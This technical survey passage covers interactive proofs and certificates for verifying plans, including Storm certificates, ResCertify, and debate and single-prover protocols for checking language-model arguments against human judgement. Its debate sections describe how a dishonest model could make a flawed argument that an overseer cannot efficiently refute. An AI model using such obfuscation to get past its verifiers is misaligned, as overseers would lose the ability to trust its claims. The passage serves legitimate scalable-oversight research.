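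### Certified probabilities in Storm

iSMC checks which outcomes are possible, but it does not calculate how likely they are. For probabilities, Chatterjee and colleagues added their fixed-point certificates to Storm, an established model checker for MDPs. Storm first builds an explicit MDP from a short description. It then computes a lower and an upper bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most one millionth, and finally checks both bounds in exact arithmetic. The tests covered expected rewards as well as probabilities of reaching a goal.

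Chatterjee and colleagues used 366 instances from a standard benchmark set, all of which Storm could build within five minutes. They added 71 others because the standard set had no models in which a policy can circulate among several states forever. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. They certified 396 instances using two methods. The two groups add up to 437 instances, but the preprint gives the total as 447, so the success rate is either 91 or 89 per cent.

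One method computes exact fractions, and the other uses interval iteration with smoothing and safe rounding. Each solved many instances that the other could not. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding often produced invalid certificates, which confirms that tiny rounding errors matter in practice. The checks also helped the team find bugs in its own code during development.

With exact fractions, producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as solving the instance without one. With interval iteration, it typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than ten million usually ran out of time. Since 24 true-or-false variables can describe over 16 million states, succinct models with 100 variables are far too large for this method unless very few of their states are reachable.

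A client can also check the exported certificate with a separate program, which Chatterjee and colleagues generated from a proof in Isabelle. The program took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million. Reading the files was a major bottleneck. Adding this check roughly doubled the total running time and caused some additional instances to run out of time or memory. The Isabelle proof covers the check but not Storm's construction of the MDP.

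### Proving that a plan exists without revealing it

Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, present zero-knowledge proofs of quantified Boolean formulas. One use they give is for a supplier to convince a client that a plan works before handing it over. In theory, a general method can turn Shamir's protocol into a zero-knowledge proof, but they consider the result too slow for real formulas. In their system, the prover gets a written proof from a solver, then convinces the verifier that every step is correct without showing the steps.

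A very short proof of this kind refutes the claim that the van can choose its bridge, y, before it learns which bridge, x, is closed. The van gets across if two clauses hold, "x or y" and "not x or not y". For either clause, an opponent who knows y can pick the value of x that does not help satisfy it, so the proof may delete x from both. This leaves "y" and "not y", which contradict each other.

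The prover can also use the opponent's winning strategy, which here is to close the bridge the van has chosen, so x = y. Substituting y for x turns the clauses into "y" and "not y" again. The prover then has to show that this ordinary formula is unsatisfiable and that the strategy never uses a later choice.

To hide the proof, the system represents each clause by a polynomial whose roots stand for the parts of the clause, such as "x" or "not y". The prover commits to these polynomials in encrypted form. Each step of the proof then becomes an equation between polynomials, which the verifier can test without learning the clauses.

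Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on formulas from a 2007 solver competition, most of them false. The system verified 72 per cent of 351 written proofs and 82 per cent of 322 winning strategies within 100 seconds. These figures exclude formulas for which the solver ran out of time, the preprocessing failed, or the proof or strategy was larger than 25 megabytes. The prover and verifier ran on cloud machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so the test did not use a verifier with little computing power.

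The researchers used old benchmarks because few proofs were available for newer ones. The 2007 competition was the latest they knew of whose benchmarks were meant for solvers that produce proofs, and they had to use old versions of two solvers because recent versions no longer produce them. For the 2023 competition, they obtained proofs for only 25 formulas.

The verifier's work grows with the length of the hidden proof, which can be exponential in the length of the formula. The system also reveals the proof's length or, in the version that uses a strategy instead, the strategy's size. For some formulas, using a strategy made proving up to 200 times faster, but a strategy can also be much larger than a written proof.

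### Resolution proofs that are too long to send

Checking a loop-free plan or a ranking-function certificate reduces to showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. A solver's resolution proof of this may be too long to send, and it does not help the prover run sum-check. Two newer protocols let the prover work from the resolution proof.

In 2024, Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin presented a protocol for proofs by the Davis–Putnam procedure. This procedure eliminates one variable at a time by combining every clause that contains the variable with every clause that contains its negation. For a formula with n variables, the prover takes time proportional to n² times the length of the proof, and the verifier takes time proportional to n² plus the length of the formula. But Czerner, Krauss and colleagues note in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026)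 that Davis–Putnam proofs are much longer than those of modern solvers.

Their own protocol, ResCertify, accepts any resolution proof, but the verifier has to question two provers that cannot communicate with each other. Three polynomials encode the proof. One gives the clause at each position in the proof, and the other two give the positions of the two clauses from which it follows. The verifier has to establish that

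- the proof begins with the clauses of the formula,
- every later clause follows from the two clauses named for it,
- those two clauses come earlier in the proof, which rules out circular reasoning, and
- the proof ends with a contradiction.

Each condition becomes an equation between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points with the first prover's help. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each of the three polynomials at a single point. It asks the second prover for these values because it has never seen the proof itself, and the first prover could invent values that fit its earlier answers. The second prover does not know those answers. A separate test checks that the second prover's replies come from multilinear polynomials.

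The verifier's time grows with the length of the formula but only with the logarithm of the length of the proof. The provers' time is proportional to the length of the proof for the part of the protocol that checks the conditions above. A planner whose solver has found a proof of manageable length could therefore convince a client without counting outcomes, provided the client can prevent two provers from communicating with each other.

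Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with a one-hour limit, and it ran out of time on only 16. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a program that reads the whole proof, and the provers sent about a thousandth of the data. If this trend continued, a one-terabyte proof would need about 50 kilobytes of messages, though Czerner and colleagues call this extrapolation speculative. The formulas were small compared with those in solver competitions, with at most 250 variables and 1,688 clauses.

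The prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that found the proofs. Neither picosat nor tracecheck is state of the art, and modern solvers use more compact proof formats. ResCertify could be adapted to some of these formats but not yet to DRAT, which allows stronger steps than resolution.

The implementation also omits the test for multilinear polynomials. The verifier therefore assumes that the solver's output has the form of a resolution proof, but still checks that the proof is correct. Even with the test, no verifier can confirm that two provers are independent, so Czerner and colleagues recommend such protocols for protection against errors but not against attacks.

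### Benchmarks and worst-case theory

IP = PSPACE guarantees a verifier that runs in time polynomial in the input length, however hard the claim is. Several of the tools do not preserve this guarantee.

| Tool | The checker's time grows with | Can this be exponential in the length of a succinct input? |
|---|---|---|
| blic | the length of the formula | no |
| iSMC | the length of the solver's trace | yes |
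| Certificates in Storm | the number of states and transitions | yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for quantified formulas | the length of the proof or strategy | yes |
| ResCertify | the length of the formula | no |

iSMC could have avoided an exponential worst case for the verifier by using the slower algorithm that doubles path lengths. It instead accepts that worst case so that the solver is faster on typical models. Written certificates involve a similar tradeoff, since they can be short for policies with a simple structure but probably not for every policy.

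The prover ran much faster in tests than its exponential time bound. In iSMC, proving an answer took about as long as finding it. This is consistent with the theory because the exponential time arises when the solver builds its diagrams, and the tests include only models for which it succeeded. Verification took at most 3.6 seconds on 53 solved benchmarks, so checking is fast once a solver has found the answer, but these tests don't measure how often the solver would succeed on an unfamiliar kind of plan.

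Running times also provide almost no evidence about soundness. If a false claim passes with probability 10^−7, a few thousand tests would probably not reveal it. A client must rely on the theorem and on the correctness of the verifier's code, so the checker generated from Isabelle is valuable even though it reads files slowly.

In at least one small test on planning problems, Karthikeyan and colleagues ran their zero-knowledge system on five problems from Blocks World, a classic planning domain in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. All the plans had fewer than five steps, and verification took up to 1,200 seconds, compared with at most 300 seconds for their circuit design examples. They present the problems as conformant planning, where a plan must work from every possible starting state. But Blocks World usually has no uncertainty, so it is unclear how much uncertainty these five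 problems involve.

The 213 problems Aminof and colleagues used to evaluate their planner would be a more demanding test, because they all have uncertain outcomes and policies that always succeed. They would also suit iSMC if their states have low ranks. A state's shortest path to the goal is never longer than its rank, so low ranks mean few rounds of backward search and a short trace.

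## What the protocols assume about access to the model

The tools in the benchmarks all start from a written model, such as a formula, a hardware design or a list of states. Many clients have no written model, though they may have a simulator, a test site, or a panel of people who can judge whether a step went well. A verifier has white-box access if it holds the formula or circuit that defines the model, and black-box access if it can only run the model on chosen inputs or draw samples from it. Sum-check, Shamir's protocol and written certificates all depend on white-box access, and no protocol can replace them when the verifier has only a simulator.

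### The step that needs the formula

In sum-check, the verifier uses the model only once, at the end. In the delivery example with three coin flips, it computed g(10, 5, 7) and got 83 modulo 97. No delivery corresponds to this point, because each flip is 0 or 1. A simulator accepts only those two values, so nobody can enter 10 for the main road.

To work out the value from ordinary runs, the verifier would need to run all eight outcomes. Suppose the van also arrived when all three flips come up 0. The polynomial would gain the term (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3), which equals −216 at (10, 5, 7), and the polynomial's value at that point would change from 83 to 61. A verifier that has run only the other seven outcomes can't determine which value is right. With 100 flips, it would have to run all 2^100 outcomes.

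Certificates need white-box access for a different reason. Their conditions must hold at every state, so the verifier has to check a complete list of states or reason about a formula that covers them all. With a simulator, it can test the conditions only at the states it picks.

### Why a simulator is not enough

Suppose a plan depends on 40 coin flips and fails in exactly one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible outcomes. A million simulator runs have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure. The prover may know which outcome fails, but a dishonest prover will not reveal it.

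Asking the prover cleverer questions does not help. Suppose the verifier in a protocol makes at most a million runs and accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3. When the plan never fails and the prover is honest, there is at least one outcome among the 2^40 that the verifier runs with probability at most 10^6/2^40. If the model is changed so that the plan fails only in that outcome, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did, and the verifier sees no difference unless it runs that outcome. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 minus about one millionth.

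This argument limits only the number of runs, not the number of rounds or the verifier's computing time. To reduce the soundness error to 1/3, the verifier needs at least a third as many runs as there are outcomes, or about 370 billion. A simulator that does a billion runs per second would need six minutes, so brute force is still feasible for 40 flips but not for 100.

Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind an oracle. In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. The protocol of Lund and colleagues is not subject to this result because it works with the formula itself. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every oracle, so the failure is not limited to specially constructed oracles. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras,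 2023) cites this work as the reason the classical theorems do not carry over to tasks that depend on a black box.

Aaronson and Wigderson later showed that if the verifier may query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle to a finite field, interactive proofs again cover everything that a computer with polynomial memory can decide with the oracle's help. They called results that still hold with this kind of access "algebrizing". Evaluating g(10, 5, 7) is such a query, and the ability to make these queries is the only one a simulator lacks.

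### What a client can still learn

When a prover is involved, it matters whether the client can control the model's randomness. Some simulators let the client set every coin flip, so it can repeat any outcome. Others draw their own random numbers, and the client can't control the randomness in a real-world trial either.

| Question about a loop-free plan | Formula or circuit | Simulator that runs chosen outcomes | Random runs only |
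|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fail? | The prover names a failing outcome | The prover names a failing outcome | Only if failures are common enough to turn up |
| Do at least s outcomes fail? | Sum-check, or hashing for an approximate answer | Hashing, for an approximate answer | Only if s is a large share of all outcomes |
| Is the failure rate below 0.1 per cent? | Sum-check or sampling | Sampling | Sampling |
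| Does it never fail? | Sum-check | No method short of running nearly everything | No method |

A client with a simulator can test a plan by sampling, without a prover. If a plan failed in 0.1 per cent of cases, 3,000 random runs would all succeed with probability 0.999^3000, which is just under 5 per cent. A client who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take three billion clean runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, about 15,000 runs are enough to tell a success probability of 62.5 per cent from one of 60 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of error either way. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. These figures assume that the simulator draws outcomes with the right probabilities and that each run ends in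 reasonable time. The policy that waits for 100 heads in a row does not meet the second assumption.

The hashing protocol of Goldwasser and Sipser works with a simulator that runs chosen outcomes, because the verifier tests only one outcome at a time. But the protocol cannot rule out rare failures.

Spot checks of a certificate have the same weakness. If a client tests the conditions for an invariant and a ranking function at 3,000 random states and finds no violation, it can conclude that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the states violate them. That bound may be worthless, because a policy can pass through a state that violates them on every run. Suppose the 100-bit counter that stops at all ones has a fault that resets it to zero halfway. Only one of its 2^100 states violates the conditions, yet the counter never reaches its goal.

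The client does better if it tests the states the policy visits in simulated runs. For the robot whose box may break, one test of state B is enough to find the fault, provided the simulator can list every outcome of an action, however unlikely. Ordinary simulation would reveal the fault only when a box broke during a run. Both methods will still miss a fault in a state the policy rarely visits.

A prover can also help a client to learn a rule from samples. In Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, the verifier sees randomly drawn inputs of an unknown function f together with their values, while the untrusted prover can query f wherever it likes. For a plan, f could record whether each outcome is a success. The two parties look for a rule that predicts f. Except with a small probability δ, the verifier must not accept a rule whose error exceeds

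α · opt + ε,

where opt is the smallest error of any rule in a chosen class, and α and ε set the tolerance.

The savings can be large. Suppose 100 flips affect a delivery but a good rule needs only k of them. Gur and colleagues give a protocol in which the number of examples the verifier needs grows with 2^k and doesn't depend on the other flips. They also cover rules that can be written as certain shallow circuits. Learning these rules to a comparable standard from random examples, without a prover, would yield a much faster algorithm for learning parities with noise, a notoriously hard problem. If the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of rules.

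The error, however, is an average over all inputs. If a plan fails in one of 2^100 outcomes, the rule "it always succeeds" has an error of 2^−100 and counts as almost perfect. So although the protocols are more efficient than sampling, they do not rule out rare failures.

### Debate between two provers

Some plans have no formula because their success depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a language model that proposes a plan in ordinary language and argues step by step that it will have the desired effect. People could judge each step, but the whole argument is too long for them to read. One example is a plan to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle and ask how a verifier can check the argument with few queries to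 that oracle.

These protocols use a second prover, B, to dispute the claim made by prover A. In the example with 2^40 outcomes, B names the failing outcome and the verifier checks it with one run. The black-box argument above no longer applies, because it assumed that nobody would tell the verifier which outcome fails.

For a computation of T steps, the debate proceeds by halving.

1. A states what the memory contains halfway through the computation.
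2. B chooses the half in which it claims to see an error.
3. The parties repeat this until a single step is left, which takes about log T rounds.
4. The verifier checks this step with a constant number of oracle queries.

A computation with a million steps takes about twenty rounds. Unlike Shamir's protocol, the debate needs no polynomials, because B chooses the half deliberately instead of at random. The theorem therefore holds with any oracle. If the computation takes T steps and uses memory S, the verifier's time is proportional to S log T. This time falls if the parties may question separate copies of each debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. In that case, A writes out the whole computation, B names one faulty step, and the verifier reads only that step and what it depends on.

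As in other doubly efficient protocols, the honest side needs only polynomial time, here even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem therefore covers only computations of polynomial length, which excludes running a plan through 2^100 outcomes. If only one of these outcomes is a failure, an honest B with a simulator would have to search for it just as the verifier would, and a dishonest A could safely claim that it does not exist. Barnes and Christiano described a general form of this difficulty, the obfuscated argument problem, in which a debater can quickly produce a flawed argument but the honest opponent would need exponential time to find the flaw. Debate helps when B can find the error and the verifier can't, for example in a long calculation that B can repeat.

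People also disagree with each other, so an oracle that stands for human judgement should give random answers. In the version of the protocol for such oracles, A states a probability at each step, such as 3/4 that a rater would call a particular study flawed. Each debater contributes a random number, and the sum determines which answer the computation continues with, so neither debater controls it. If B thinks the stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate. The verifier then samples real answers to this one question and compares them with A's probability.

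Errors too small to detect individually could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of η in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final result by less than Kη. The verifier then needs a number of samples proportional to K². The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can increase.

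Whether a plan meets this condition depends on how its steps combine. If the oracle decides whether each of the three routes in the delivery is open, K is about 1.3. Even then, the published protocol has such a large constant that the protocol would take around 35 million samples of the disputed question, if its logarithm is natural. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants that they consider more reliable.

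For longer plans, K can be too large for the theorem to save work. If a plan succeeds only when all of its 1,000 steps do, and each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the plan succeeds with probability 0.37. If every step were certain to succeed, that probability would be 1. A change of 0.001 in the oracle can therefore change the result by 0.63, so K must be above 600. The theorem saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here.

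### One prover and a computation that tolerates errors

Debate also requires two equally capable models, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. They cite Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem that no efficient single-prover protocol can cover every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check all of them, as in the plan with one failing outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which a few checks are enough.

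In the paper, a computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. The definition allows for a changed answer also changing later questions that depend on it. The paper's simplest protocol for robust computations has four steps.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short hash that commits it to this list.
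2. It proves, by a cryptographic method due to Kilian, that it knows a list which matches the hash and with which the computation accepts.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle itself and rejects if any answer differs.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the probability that all the selected ones are true is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14 per cent. If fewer are false, robustness ensures the result is still correct. For ε = 0.01, the verifier checks 200 answers, whether the computation uses ten thousand or ten million. The theorem gives a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition reduces.

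This protocol is secure only against provers that lack the computing power to break the hash function, but Chen and colleagues also give versions without this restriction. For a soundness error of 2^−σ, these need about σ/ε queries if no question depends on an earlier answer. If the questions form d levels, each of which may depend on earlier ones, the number of queries rises to about σd/ε, and the prover must first send a checksum of each level so that it cannot change its answers later. The parties also exchange more data, in proportion to ε times the total number of questions.

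A computation that checks whether a plan succeeds under every outcome has almost no robustness, because changing a single answer can reverse the result. The protocol would therefore need more queries than there are outcomes.

A probability threshold with a margin is much more suitable. Suppose the client chooses a million simulated deliveries at random, and the supplier runs them and claims that more than 61.25 per cent succeed. If the true share is 60 per cent or less, the supplier must have falsified over 1.25 per cent of the results. The client reruns 370 deliveries of its choice and finds a false result with probability above 99 per cent. Without the supplier, the client would need the 15,000 runs calculated earlier to tell 60 from 62.5 per cent. It needs fewer runs here because it is looking for false results instead of estimating a proportion, so its work grows with 1/ε and not with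 1/ε². True shares between the two thresholds are not a problem, since the soundness proof uses robustness only when the claim is false.

Long plans are again the difficult case. If all 1,000 steps must be judged sound, one false answer among 1,000 changes the verdict. Redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, would not help with this plan, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it could make many tasks robust. With 101 people per step, there are 101,000 answers, and 51 false ones about the same step are enough to reverse the verdict on that step and on the whole plan. Those 51 are 0.05 per cent of the answers, so the verifier would need nearly 4,000 questions, whereas asking one person about each step takes only 1,000. Adding more people per step would barely change the percentage. Chen and colleagues list as open problems which realistic tasks are robust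 and how to make the idea of redundancy precise.

Their other condition is that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one query, and the computation does not have to be robust. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer, and proves that the computation accepts with these answers. The verifier picks a random field element u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle to check that F(u) is the correct answer to G(u). For a computation with a million gates and an oracle of degree 100, a false F agrees with the correct answers at no more than 10^8 points. In a field with 2^128 elements, it therefore passes with probability at most about 3 × 10^−31, if the prover cannot break the commitment.

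But G(u) is usually not a real question, just as (10, 5, 7) is not a real delivery. Chen and colleagues state that the parties must be able to query the oracle's polynomial at every field point. Any database with N entries has a low-degree polynomial, a multilinear one in log N variables, but computing it at a random point normally takes all N entries. Neither a simulator nor a human judge can supply that value. A client that has the model's formula can compute it, but that client has white-box access and could have used sum-check from the start.

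The formal definition also seems narrower than Chen and colleagues intend. It encodes each question as a single field element. Suppose a polynomial in one variable is always 0 or 1 on 2^n field elements. It must take one of those values at least 2^(n−1) times, so it is either constant or has degree exponential in n. Taken literally, the condition excludes every useful yes-or-no oracle. Using one field element per bit of the question, as in the database example, avoids the problem, and the protocol appears to still work if the prover commits to one polynomial for each bit.

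### A person as the verifier

In debate and in the single-prover protocols, human answers define what is correct, and an algorithm is the verifier. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the verifier is a person who questions a language model about a claim and may make mistakes when checking its answers.

Two numbers describe each check. If the person carries it out correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most q. The person carries it out correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim survives with probability at most

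1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after every passed check. They reject the claim if a check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

The running example is a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks randomly chosen ones against the records. If exactly one requirement is violated, each check has a 1/J chance of choosing it, and checking it reveals the conflict with probability c. With 100 requirements and c = 0.99, the organiser needs 302 random checks to reduce the probability of missing the conflict to δ = 0.05. Checking every requirement once takes only 100 checks and finds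 the conflict with probability 0.99.

Each additional check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim, because a mistake by the organiser can make a correct schedule fail. Zhang and colleagues guarantee acceptance only with the probability that every check goes right. Over 302 checks, that probability is 0.99^302, or less than 5 per cent, even if the model always answers well.

Random checks work much better when a false claim affects many of them. In Freivalds' test, a wrong matrix product passes each check with probability at most 1/2, even if only one entry is wrong, so five checks are enough for δ = 0.05. Arithmetisation similarly makes one failing outcome in a plan affect many checks. The verifier needs the matrices for Freivalds' test and the formula for arithmetisation, just as the organiser needs the complete schedule and the records.

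The person may also ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious, as long as each round includes a random check with some fixed probability. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on two sets of difficult exam questions, using a second language model as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the experiments do not estimate c for human reviewers.

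### Agreeing on the model

Even with white-box access, the prover and the verifier may not be using the same model. In the Storm experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, the models were first written in PRISM or Jani, two modelling languages. Their soundness proof does not cover the expansion of these descriptions into explicit MDPs, or the programs that write and read the files.

The checker cannot detect an error made before it receives the MDP. For example, the robot that can break down delivers its box with probability 0.83. If the expansion dropped the transition to the broken state and scaled up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the robot would always succeed in the resulting MDP. A valid certificate would then prove a success probability of 1.

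A client can guard against this by expanding the description with a second program and comparing the results. For an explicit model, the comparison visits every state once, as the certificate check already does. Sum-check and certificates written as formulas need no expansion, because the verifier works directly with the formulas for single steps. The verifier must still trust the program that translates the modelling language into formulas, but that program is probably simpler than one that enumerates millions of states.

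All of these protocols assume that the verifier has a description of what it wants checked, even if the verifier is too weak to carry out the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could work without such a description. A verifier would lack one if it asked for a good plan but could not, even in principle, write down a procedure for recognising it.
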